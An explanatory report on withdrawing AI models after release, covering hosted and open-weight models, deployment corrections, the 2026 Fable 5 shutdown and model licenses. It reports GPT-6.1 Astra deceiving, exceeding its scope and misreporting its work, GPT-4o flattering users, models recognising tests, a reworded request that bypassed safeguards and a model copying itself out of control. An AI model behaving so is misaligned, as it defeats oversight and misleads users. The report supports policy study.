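# Withdrawing AI models after release: licenses, takedowns, staged access and escrow

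## What can a developer still control after a model is released?

Withdrawing an AI model means reducing access to it after its developer has released it. Companies routinely retire old models for ordinary reasons such as cost, but safety researchers and governments worry about models that turn out after release to have a dangerous capability. This is an ability that could enable serious harm, such as finding and exploiting software flaws or helping to make biological weapons. The developer's options then depend mostly on who holds the model's weights.

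### Weights and the forms of release

A current AI model is, in practice, a very large file of numbers called weights. During training, a computer adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model produces useful output. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review guided by more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model costs far less, and copying the file costs almost nothing. Anyone who has the file and enough computing power can run the model without asking its developer.

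A hosted model runs on servers that its developer or a partner controls, and users never receive the weights. They use the model through a chat application or have their own software send it requests through an application programming interface (API). Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model, which means training it a little further on their own examples, but the weights still stay on the servers. Bengio and colleagues give Anthropic's Claude 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 as examples of models behind an API.

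An open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, is one whose weights anyone can download, often from a platform such as Hugging Face or GitHub. Most developers who publish weights keep back the training code and data, and some attach restrictive license conditions, as Meta does with Llama. "Open-weight" therefore does not mean "open source", although people often use the terms interchangeably.

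In a gated download, a middle option between hosting and open publication, the developer gives the weights only to people who first apply or accept terms. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) proposes such gates, with registration and identity checks, for systems that are capable but still short of the frontier. It lists monitoring and revocation among the powers that remain "where gated". That is right for gated access to a hosted model but doubtful for a gated download. Once an applicant has the weights, the developer knows a name and may have a contract, but has no more technical control over that copy than over one that a stranger downloaded.

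### Four meanings of withdrawal

The word "withdrawal" covers four different acts.

A developer can end hosted access to a model. The server operator stops answering requests from all users or only some, and those users lose access immediately. Anthropic did this with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, after the US government restricted access to that model and to Claude Mythos 5.

A developer can also try to end a user's legal permission to use the model. People normally download weights under a license, which sets out what they may do with the file. Ending the license at the licensor's choice is called revocation, and ending it because the user broke the terms is called termination for breach. Both change what the user may lawfully do, but the downloaded file still works as before.

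To stop further distribution, a developer can delete its own uploads, refuse access to new applicants, or ask a platform to remove copies that other people have posted. Removal from a platform is called a takedown, and it affects people who do not yet have the weights. Those who already have them keep their copies, though they may lose a convenient place to download them again.

Finally, a developer can stop existing copies of a hosted model from running by switching off the servers. Stopping downloaded copies would require access to other people's computers, and an ordinary weights file contains nothing that would give the developer that access.

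| Form of release | End hosted access | End legal permission | Stop further distribution | Stop existing copies from running |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Yes | Yes, through the terms of service | Little to stop, since users have no files | Yes, if no copy has leaked |
| Gated download | Only on servers the developer or its partners control | Depends on the license | Yes at the gate, but recipients may pass copies on | Not with an ordinary weights file |
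| Open-weight model | Only on servers the developer or its partners control | Depends on the license | In part: the developer's own uploads, and others' where platforms cooperate | Not with an ordinary weights file |

Many models belong in more than one row. Z.ai, a Chinese developer also known as Zhipu AI, published the weights of its model GLM-5.2 and also sells access to it through an API. Switching off the API would inconvenience its customers but would not affect copies already downloaded.

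A developer's strong control over a hosted model also depends on nobody stealing the weights. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centers may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated attackers. A developer whose weights had leaked could still close its own service, but would otherwise be in much the same position as one that had published them, without having had the chance to prepare the model for publication.

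A host has alternatives to withdrawing a model and would often choose one of them first. Toh and Jain note that it can monitor usage, limit the rate of requests, detect unusual activity, cut off individual users, update the safeguards and investigate abuse, as well as discontinue the model altogether. They argue that once somebody has downloaded the weights, the developer loses each of these powers "with respect to that copy". A host that discovers a flaw can repair it for every user at once, whereas the developer of an open-weight model can only publish a corrected version. As Bengio and colleagues point out, the developer cannot guarantee that anyone will adopt it, and a person who wants the dangerous behavior has good reason to keep the old file.

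### Why dangerous capabilities come to light late

This matters mainly because developers cannot find every dangerous capability before release. One reason is that testers try a limited set of tasks in limited time. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after deployment. Outside testers may also start late. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) completed its assessment on July 8, after the weights had been publicly available for three weeks.

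A model's abilities can also grow after its release. Developers increasingly improve models through post-training, which covers further training and other techniques applied after the expensive initial training. Giving a model more computing power for each answer or connecting it to software tools can also improve its performance without changing its weights. A test result therefore describes a model as the testers set it up, and a later user with better tools may get better performance from the same weights.

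Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, shows how large the effect of post-training can be. According to the company's announcement of August 14, 2026, quoted in noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026), the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and "every gain comes from post-training". Z.ai trained the model to find security flaws by rewarding it for doing so in practice environments. The largest gain was on ExploitBench, where DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the model's score more than doubled, which the company had not intended. ExploitBench, as CAISI defines it, measures whether a model that is given a vulnerability (a flaw in software) can develop a complete exploit (a working method of attack that uses the flaw). Z.ai did this training with its own data and expertise, and an outsider might not have matched it. But the base model was already public, so Z.ai could not have prevented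 anyone from trying.

Removing a model's safeguards is much cheaper than making it more capable. Toh and Jain collect experiments in which researchers undid the safety training of open-weight models, in one case (the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2-Chat) for less than $200 of computing. They conclude that a safety evaluation of the original model does not carry over to its derivatives, the versions that other people make by training, compressing, merging or editing the weights. By the time a developer decides to withdraw a model, the most dangerous version may be a derivative that the developer has never seen.

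### The case of GLM-5.3

Z.ai first gave access only to selected security partners, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen, reporting on the same announcement, list further protections: systems to screen risky requests, monitoring of the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring run separately from the model, so anyone who downloads the weights can leave them out. The refusal training is part of the weights, but cheap fine-tuning removes it. After two weeks of safety evaluation, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT license, a short, permissive license common in open-source software.

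About a month later, Anthropic published *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which examined what the model could do and how well its safeguards held. GLM-5.3 developed working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In simulated tests, researchers posing as attackers used simple techniques to get around its safeguards and succeeded between 64% and 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Anthropic's own safeguarded Claude models.

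An attacker with a 12% success rate can try again with little effort. If each attempt had an independent 12% chance, ten attempts would produce at least one success about 72% of the time (1 − 0.88¹⁰). This is only a rough guide, because real attempts are unlikely to be independent: some flaws are easier to exploit than others, and successes probably cluster on those. The 12% figure also covers only known flaws, not the harder job of discovering a new flaw and then exploiting it.

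Anthropic competes with Z.ai and keeps its own weights private, so its comparison of the two companies' safeguards deserves some caution. Evaluations by other organizations support the finding about capability. In its own assessment, published on September 17, CAISI had ranked GLM-5.3 above other open-weight models in cyber capability. The security firm Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage simulated attacks, and the model completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Fasano and colleagues note that the same abilities can help people defend computer systems.

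Hazards also surface late because users find new methods after a model is released. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), a study from the research group Epoch AI, examined the "patch gap", the time between the publication of a security fix and its arrival on users' computers. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, publishes the code of its fixes before it ships them. The researchers had GLM-5.3 work backward from those fixes to the flaws and then build attacks on them. The model did this by itself, with about $1,000 of computing, and the experiments compromised six recent Firefox releases. An attacker could read a victim's files and steal saved passwords if the victim just loaded a web page. The study appeared on October 30, two months after the weights became public, and the weights had not changed in that time.

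### Is publication irreversible?

The common view is that Z.ai could not have withdrawn GLM-5.3 after release, even if it had read these studies and wanted to. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), developers who release open weights permanently lose the ability to "withdraw models", control who uses them or improve their safeguards. AISI also says that open-weight models give people a dependable base to build on because no provider can change or discontinue them. This helps researchers who need the same model next year and businesses that have built products on it, but it also makes dangerous models hard to withdraw.

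Bengio and colleagues also call open-weight releases irreversible. Their narrower, more exact claim is that once weights are available for public download, "there is no way to implement a wholesale ...". This is hard to dispute for ordinary weights files, because the developer has no list of the copies and no connection to the machines that hold them, and a single surviving copy is enough to produce more.

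The claim covers all existing copies at once, so it does not imply that removing a model achieves nothing. The same passage calls removal from hosting platforms a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though motivated ones can still find a copy that somebody has stored or posted elsewhere. It also does not settle whether Z.ai could close its own API or take back the permission it gave under the MIT license, or how far it could stop new people from obtaining the file. Those questions depend on who runs the servers, what the license and the courts allow, and how platforms respond.

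## What happens when a developer switches off a hosted model?

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can shut it down within hours. Anthropic received the US government's order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on June 12, 2026, and announced late that night that it had cut off every customer. But a complete shutdown also takes the model away from everyone who uses it harmlessly, and a host can often take a narrower measure first.

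### From blocked accounts to full shutdown

In *Deployment corrections*, written for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) gave the first systematic account of the measures a host can take. Their approach borrows from cybersecurity, where companies plan for break-ins they expect despite their defenses. They define a deployment correction as a restriction that a developer places on a released model in response to dangerous behavior or misuse. They exclude models with public weights, for which they call such restrictions "largely unenforceable".

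They sort the measures into limits on users, frequency of use, capabilities and purposes, with shutdown as the last resort. The table below reorders the main measures from narrowest to broadest.

| Measure | What the developer does | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Block accounts | Refuses requests from particular users or groups | A banned user may return under another name |
| Check identities | Serves only people who prove who they are, or who are on an approved list | The developer needs the records before the emergency |
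| Limit use | Caps the number of requests or users | One dangerous answer may be enough to do harm |
| Tighten filters | Screens requests and answers, and blocks suspect ones | Filters also stop legitimate work, and some users get around them |
| Remove a feature | Ends fine-tuning, web browsing or long inputs, for example | Products that rely on the feature break |
| Roll back a version | Replaces the model with an earlier one | The earlier version may have the same fault |
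| Shut down | Answers no requests at all | Harmless users lose access too |

A developer that has drawn up a list of approved customers in advance can close its model to the public while emergency services and energy companies keep using it. O'Brien and colleagues imagine a company whose customers turn its model into autonomous agents, some of which then run a campaign to destabilize a small country. The company brings back an hourly limit on requests but exempts listed customers whose work is critical to safety. In another scenario, the company rejects the same exemption because the attackers have a tool good enough to break into the exempt accounts.

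Shutdown also has degrees. A developer can take the model off the market, cut power to the machines that run it, or forbid its return until an independent reviewer approves. It can also destroy the model, which is the only step it cannot reverse.

O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish containment, which stops the immediate harm, from remediation, which repairs the cause. Blocking one account may take minutes, but retraining a model and testing the repair can take far longer, so a host often needs a crude measure to use while it prepares a better one. The host also has to notice the problem. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up to the 2023 report, includes continuous logging and thresholds for action in what a developer must have in place beforehand.

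When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, the best-known shutdowns were of models that had embarrassed their developers. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled Galactica, a model for scientific writing, after three days because it produced false information. Developers have since built many of the narrower measures into their products from the start. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes it as the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability, meaning it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human guidance. The Next Web (2026) reported that OpenAI's safety systems can pause or stop work that looks like an attack, and that business customers get the model only after an administrator turns it on.

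Anthropic relies heavily on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that inspect requests and answers. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's servers send it to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, so the user still gets an answer. In effect, Anthropic withholds one group of abilities and leaves the rest of the model in service. It also keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate attempts to get around the safeguards, and it admits that this policy has hurt it with customers.

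### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026, Anthropic shared a first Mythos model with a limited group of companies and institutions, and warned that the model was too good at finding software vulnerabilities for wider distribution (Wingrove and Metz, 2026, *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*). On June 9 it released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 went with fewer safeguards to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, an invitation-only program for defensive security work.

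Before the launch, testers from the US government, the UK's AISI and private organizations had spent thousands of hours in total working with Anthropic to attack Fable 5's safeguards. None found a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release, according to iTnews' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*.

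Three days after the launch, Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, placed both models under export controls in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Anthropic needed a license to provide the models to anyone outside the United States or to any foreign person inside it. Axios described the penalties for violations as financial and civil, but PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reported a threat of criminal prosecution.

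#### Why a limit on foreigners became a worldwide shutdown

The order's terms did not restrict American users. But it took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality as requests came in, as the company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). An internet address shows roughly where a person is, but it cannot distinguish a French engineer in Boston from an American colleague, and the order treated the two differently. The order even covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

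Many requests also reach Anthropic through the software of other companies, which are its direct customers, so Anthropic may know nothing about the person typing. O'Brien and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that a developer could identify such indirect users only with identity checks and data-sharing arrangements. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised its clients that an American company might face the same problem internally if its tools passed foreign employees' prompts to the models.

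Anthropic had one evening to comply, and cutting off every user of the model was the only way it could be sure of doing so. With a few weeks, it could perhaps have collected proof of nationality from enough customers to keep part of the service open. Its other models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online.

#### The disputed bypass

The order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

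Anthropic disputed the importance of the bypass from the first evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company wrote that the government had given it only verbal evidence, and that the technique essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It said the vulnerabilities in the demonstration it reviewed were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Anthropic did not mention exploit code in that statement. It did in its fuller account of June 30, where it added that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese lab Moonshot, and even the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

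Anthropic also objected on principle. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a transparent, fair statutory process "grounded in technical facts". It believed that no company could yet make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks, so no developer could release a new model if one narrow bypass were enough to justify a recall. More than 80 security executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, supported the company in an open letter that weekend and asked the administration to lift the restrictions.

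The government's case is harder to set out because, as Just Security noted at the time, it did not publish the order or its reasons. Reporters obtained parts of the order. In the letter, Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them by diversion. An administration official told Axios that the bypass had alarmed the administration and that officials had first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, which the official expected to take a few weeks. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) also mentions reported requests to Amodei to pull Fable voluntarily.

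These reasons go beyond the flaws in Amazon's report. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. An official who learned within three days of launch that someone had got past them, even in a small way, could reasonably ask what a hostile intelligence service might do with more time. Anthropic's comparison with weaker models shows that this bypass yielded nothing special, but it doesn't rule out a more serious one later. A government that wants time to repair its own systems also has a reason for delay, regardless of how serious this bypass was.

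That last reason also has a weakness, because it would apply to any model with comparable abilities, and the government had reportedly tested this one and let the release go ahead. If officials needed several weeks to prepare, they could have asked for them before June 9, when a delay would not have broken anyone's software. The public evidence favors Anthropic's side of the argument about the Amazon technique. Whether the wider worry justified the order depends on intelligence and the state of government networks, neither of which outsiders can judge.

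#### Partial return and restoration

The government first eased the restrictions on June 26, when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief compute officer that the company's work with the government had "yielded significant progress" and allowed it to release Mythos 5 to certain trusted partners. Bove puts the group at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the government let the version with fewer safeguards return before the heavily guarded one. This makes sense if the decision was about who would use the model, because Anthropic knew who the Mythos partners were and could restrict access to them.

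Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on its own platforms the next day, 19 days after the shutdown. Customers on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds got it back soon after. A set of US organizations regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic continued to negotiate access for its other partners in the US and abroad.

Anthropic trained a new safeguard classifier before the model returned. By the company's account, it blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also said that researchers at CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, had examined the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That view, as Anthropic summarizes it, fits poorly with the department's decision to shut the model down.

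The company also made promises about future releases:

- Government evaluators will get early access to models that advance the state of the art in areas relevant to national security, along with the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release.
- Anthropic will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will supply staff and computing power for joint research.
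- It will help to develop a voluntary security standard for the whole industry.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the added safeguards as part of an agreement with the government. Anthropic presents the promises as its own commitments and as partly a continuation of earlier cooperation. It is unclear how far the government insisted on each of them.

Anthropic also began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The proposal scores how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easily others could find it. Amazon's technique, as Anthropic describes it, would score low on the first two. It probably wouldn't score low on ease of use, since asking a model to review and fix some code takes little skill. The scale could have helped the two sides in the June dispute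 specify where they disagreed, though it might not have settled the dispute.

Anthropic acknowledged that the repaired model's new classifier flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often. Within days, some users complained that Fable 5 refused basic biology questions and sent more of their programming work to Opus 4.8. A hosted model can therefore return under the same name but behave noticeably differently, and customers cannot keep the old version.

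### Two decisions that OpenAI made itself

In April 2025, OpenAI reversed an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, without being forced to by any government. The update had made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, encouraged their anger and supported impulsive decisions. OpenAI described the events in two posts, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* and *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (both 2025). It finished releasing the update on Friday, April 25. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from complaints and its own monitoring that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a hosted model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

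This is close to the sequence that O'Brien and colleagues recommend, in which quick containment is followed by a more thorough repair. The switch went smoothly because a recent version without the fault was ready to take over. Most users noticed only a change in the tone of the answers, and nobody lost access. The failure happened before release, when OpenAI did not test for sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company went ahead because other test results looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version. A developer that relies on user approval to find problems will probably miss sycophancy, because a sycophantic model pleases its users.

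GPT-6.1 Astra was never released to the public, though news reports sometimes group it with withdrawn models. OpenAI had planned to launch it in October but confirmed on September 28, 2026 that it would not. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what people asked of it without checking with them. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether a model stays within its authorized scope and whether it reports truthfully on what it has done.

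Gangwar (2026) writes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that OpenAI had expected the model to be a major improvement at handling tasks without human help. Its faults would have mattered most in that kind of work, since a person who hands over a long task has to rely on the model's own report of what it did.

| | GPT-4o update, April 2025 | GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 |
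|---|---|---|
| Who noticed the problem | Users, and OpenAI's monitoring after release | OpenAI's testers before release |
| Had it reached the public? | Yes, for several days | No |
| OpenAI's decision | Restore the previous version | Cancel the launch |
| Effect on customers | A change in the model's behavior | They kept the models they already had |

Cancelling a launch is much easier on customers than recalling a model, because nobody has built anything on the unreleased model. The developer still gives up the expected sales and must explain the decision. It also still has the model, which can do no harm through public access but could still be run by employees or have its weights stolen. Jain said that OpenAI wanted to develop its models safely inside the company as well as for its users.

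Neither case shows what a company would do if a popular model that had been in service for a year turned out to be dangerous and had no safe predecessor. OpenAI could easily undo the GPT-4o update, and it could cancel GPT-6.1 Astra before anyone depended on it. The closest case is Fable 5 in June 2026, when a government forced an unwilling developer to act.

### What customers lose

Companies build hosted models into their own products through the API, and a shutdown can break those products without warning. After June 12, Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every internal tool, sales platform and automated workflow that called Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including software set to adopt the newest model automatically. Customers then had to disable or redirect those connections and make sure that no outside supplier was still sending requests to a suspended model.

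Another model may replace it, but often not immediately. The replacement may need new testing, and a company's promises to its customers or the rules of its industry may restrict which models it can use. The customers who lost Mythos 5 were cyber defenders who used it to look for flaws before attackers found them, so the shutdown took away a security tool. The government's early exemption for cyber defenders suggests that officials also recognized this problem.

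Ordinary model retirements give users time to adjust. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day, according to Analytics Insight. Some of these users had formed strong emotional attachments to it. Even a small share of ChatGPT's users is a large number of people, and they would have no time to prepare if a developer had to remove such a model overnight.

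O'Brien and colleagues expected this dependence to make companies reluctant to switch off a model. Tay and Galactica were withdrawn before anyone relied on them, but customers may now use a model in work where an interruption causes serious economic loss or even deaths. The developer would also lose business to competitors, and the less careful competitors would gain most. Anthropic had to weigh this while preparing to sell shares to the public. One risk to that plan, according to Bove, is that the government might switch off its models again.

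O'Brien and colleagues propose remedies that have to be in place before a model is switched off. Contracts should reserve the developer's right to restrict the model and exempt emergencies from any guarantee of continuous service, so that the developer isn't pushed to restore a dangerous model to avoid a penalty. Customers in critical industries should keep a fallback, either another model or human staff, and should be the first to be told when something goes wrong. Fable 5 had been public for only three days when it went offline, which limited how much anyone could have built on it. A similar order against an older model would probably cause far more disruption.

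### When the power to switch off is itself a risk

A customer may also object to the developer's control even if the developer never exercises it. For example, in early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Defense Department use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. After contract talks failed, the department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which barred the department and its partners from using the company's products.

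On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). A supplier that can change a model's behavior, tighten its filters or end the service has some power over any operation that relies on it. A commander would understandably worry that a supplier that has already refused certain uses might do so again at a bad moment.

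Courts have disagreed about Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for what Anthropic had said. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the September ruling in the other case, but that ruling still stood in mid-November.

The ruling is a problem for anyone who wants developers to keep the power to withdraw their models. The safeguards that O'Brien and colleagues recommend all require the developer to stay in control after the sale, which the Pentagon objected to. The Commerce Department, by contrast, relied on that control in June, when it could take Fable 5 offline worldwide only because Anthropic still controlled the model. If Anthropic had given its customers the weights, as a military buyer might prefer, an order to the company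 would not have stopped them from using their copies.

*Fable's Return and Fallout* argues that countries that saw Washington cut off access in the June shutdown have a strong reason to develop their own models or find less restrictive suppliers. Open-weight models are an obvious alternative, and Z.ai released one, GLM-5.2, while Fable 5 was still offline. Frequent or unpredictable shutdowns of hosted models could therefore push some customers toward models that nobody can withdraw.

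### What a shutdown cannot undo

Switching off a model does not undo the answers it has already given. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a user who has designed a dangerous pathogen with a model's help. Blocking the account may be enough if the developer acts before the user circulates the design. After that, the developer has failed to contain that incident, though further restrictions can still stop other people from doing the same. Similarly, code that exploits a software flaw runs without the model and will keep working until somebody repairs the flaw and users install the repair.

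A shutdown also doesn't stop people from running stolen weights. O'Brien and colleagues add the more speculative possibility that a model might copy itself out of its developer's control. As a partial answer, they suggest that cloud companies could look for unauthorized copies and shut them down, because running a large model for many users takes a great deal of computing power, most of it in those companies' data centers. This would work better against a large public service than against a small group that runs the model on its own machines.

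The third gap concerns distillation, in which somebody sends a hosted model many requests, saves the answers, and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model is usually an imperfect copy, but it can acquire some of the first one's skills even if the person training it never sees the original weights. It runs from its own weights, so it continues to work after the original goes offline.

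The narrower measures can help limit copying if the host adopts them early enough. A cap on requests slows the collection of training data, blocking suspicious accounts can interrupt it, and filtering out a dangerous answer keeps that answer from being collected. A shutdown prevents further collection, but anyone who has saved earlier answers can still train on them.

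## What do model licenses say about ending permission?

Whether a developer can end people's legal permission to use downloaded weights depends first on the license. A license can be written to end when the user breaks its terms, when the licensor chooses to end it, or when someone finds that the model is dangerous. Most licenses on today's open-weight models either end when the user breaks the terms or include none of these conditions, and no widely used license ends because the model is found to be dangerous.

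### The current texts

Many developers release models under licenses written for ordinary software. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) classified about 605,000 license labels on models and found that 63% were permissive, meaning that they require little more than credit. The MIT license, which Z.ai chose for GLM-5.3, is one of these. It lets anyone use, copy, modify and sell the material if they keep the copyright notice and the license text with it. It doesn't state how long the permission lasts or whether the licensor can revoke it. The Apache License 2.0 expressly makes its copyright grant perpetual and irrevocable. Only its separate patent grant can end, if the user brings a patent suit over the licensed work.

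Two licenses from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI have no clause on termination, revocation or deletion. The *Modified MIT License* (2025), which came with the model Kimi K2, adds to the MIT text only a requirement that very large commercial products display the model's name. The company wrote a new license for Kimi K3, released in July 2026, and published it on the model's *Kimi-K3* page. That license requires businesses that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million in 12 months to sign a separate agreement before using K3 commercially.

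OpenMDW, from the Linux Foundation, is a permissive license designed for AI models that covers the weights, code, data and documentation together. Nvidia had put 19 models under version 1.1 by August 2026, according to *For Approval* (Dolan, 2026), the foundation's request for official recognition of the license as open source.

Other companies wrote their own contracts with more conditions, including Meta's *LLAMA 4 COMMUNITY LICENSE AGREEMENT* (2025), Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* and the community license of Stability AI, known for its image generators. The OpenRAIL family ("RAIL" stands for Responsible AI License) falls in between, with a broad grant like Apache's and a list of forbidden uses. One version, CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), came with the first Stable Diffusion image models.

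| License | How long permission lasts | What ends it | Must the user delete the model? | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | Not stated | Nothing stated | No | No clause |
| Apache 2.0 | Perpetual, irrevocable | A patent suit by the user ends the patent grant only | No | No clause |
| Modified MIT (Kimi K2) | Not stated | Nothing stated | No | No clause |
| Kimi K3 License | Not stated | Nothing stated | No | No clause |
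| Llama 4 | Until terminated | Breach, if Meta so decides; a suit by the user claiming that Llama infringes its rights | Yes | No clause |
| Gemma terms (models before Gemma 4) | Until terminated | Breach, if Google so decides | Yes, with derivative models | Google may update the model and the list of forbidden uses |
| Stability AI Community License | Until terminated; the grant is "revocable" | Breach, if Stability so decides; annual revenue above $1 million; a suit by the user claiming infringement | Yes, with derivative models | Stability may update its use policy |
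| CreativeML OpenRAIL-M | Perpetual, irrevocable copyright grant | A patent suit by the user ends the patent grant only | No | Users must make reasonable efforts to run the latest version |
| OpenMDW 1.1 | Not stated | A patent or copyright suit by the user over the materials | No | No clause |

The licenses differ in what users must delete. Google and Stability AI both require users whose license has ended to delete derivative models as well as the original. Google's definition of a derivative includes a separate model trained on Gemma's answers to perform similarly. Meta requires users to delete only the "Llama Materials" and lets them own the modifications they make. Those materials include "any portion" of the model, so Meta could argue that a fine-tuned Llama still contains them, but its license is less clear about derivatives than the other two.

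Google has given up its termination right for its newest models. It announced in *Gemma 4* (April 2, 2026) that the model would be the first Gemma under Apache 2.0, so that developers would not have to "navigate prescriptive terms of service". Earlier Gemma models stay under the old terms, so Google can still end a Gemma 3 user's license and demand deletion if the user breaks the rules, but it has no comparable clause for Gemma 4. DeepSeek has made a similar change, from a custom license with use restrictions to MIT, as TechTarget's *A legal minefield* reports.

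The law firm Cooley told clients in *Unlocking the Weights* in August 2026 that open-weight licenses were increasingly customized. Kimi K3's license fits that description. Its new conditions protect Moonshot's revenue and brand but give the company no way to recall the model.

### Breach, free choice and hazard

A breach clause is a poor tool for withdrawing a dangerous model. It works against one user at a time, and only after the licensor learns of the breach. Someone who has followed every rule keeps permission even if the model turns out to be far more dangerous than anyone knew at release. An attacker has usually broken the license already and is unlikely to heed a termination notice. The lawsuit clauses in the table protect licensors and other users from litigation and are unrelated to the model's abilities.

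Stability AI's license comes closest to letting the licensor end permission at will, because it calls its grants "revocable". But its termination clause mentions only breach. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms, reports that Stability describes the license as revocable when a user violates it and gives safety as one of its reasons. On that reading, "revocable" adds little to the termination clause. A licensor that wanted to end the license at will could have written that it may do so at any time, for any reason, by giving notice.

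A licensor can withdraw some permission by changing its list of forbidden uses. Stability AI's license binds users, even those who run the weights on their own machines, to an *Acceptable Use Policy* that the company may update. In July 2025 Stability added a ban on sexually explicit content. Civitai's *Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change* (2025) announced that the image-sharing site would remove Stability's core models from its image generator as a result. The models had not changed, and Civitai acted the day before the new policy took effect. Google reserves the same right to update its *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy*.

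If a hazard were discovered after release, a company could in theory add the dangerous use to its list of prohibited uses, treat anyone who continued as in breach, and end their licenses. This would probably have limited effect. Google's policy already forbids dangerous, illegal and malicious activities, so adding cyberattacks would hardly change what an attacker may do. To withdraw the model from everyone, Google would have to forbid all uses, which would strain the meaning of "use policy". A court might also refuse to apply the new list to people who accepted the old one.

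Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* requires licensees to disclose known dangers of their AI systems to the people who use them. A company that has built a product on Llama could therefore breach the policy if it learns of a dangerous capability and doesn't warn its customers. But a company that gives the warning may keep using the model.

### Remote restriction and the duty to update

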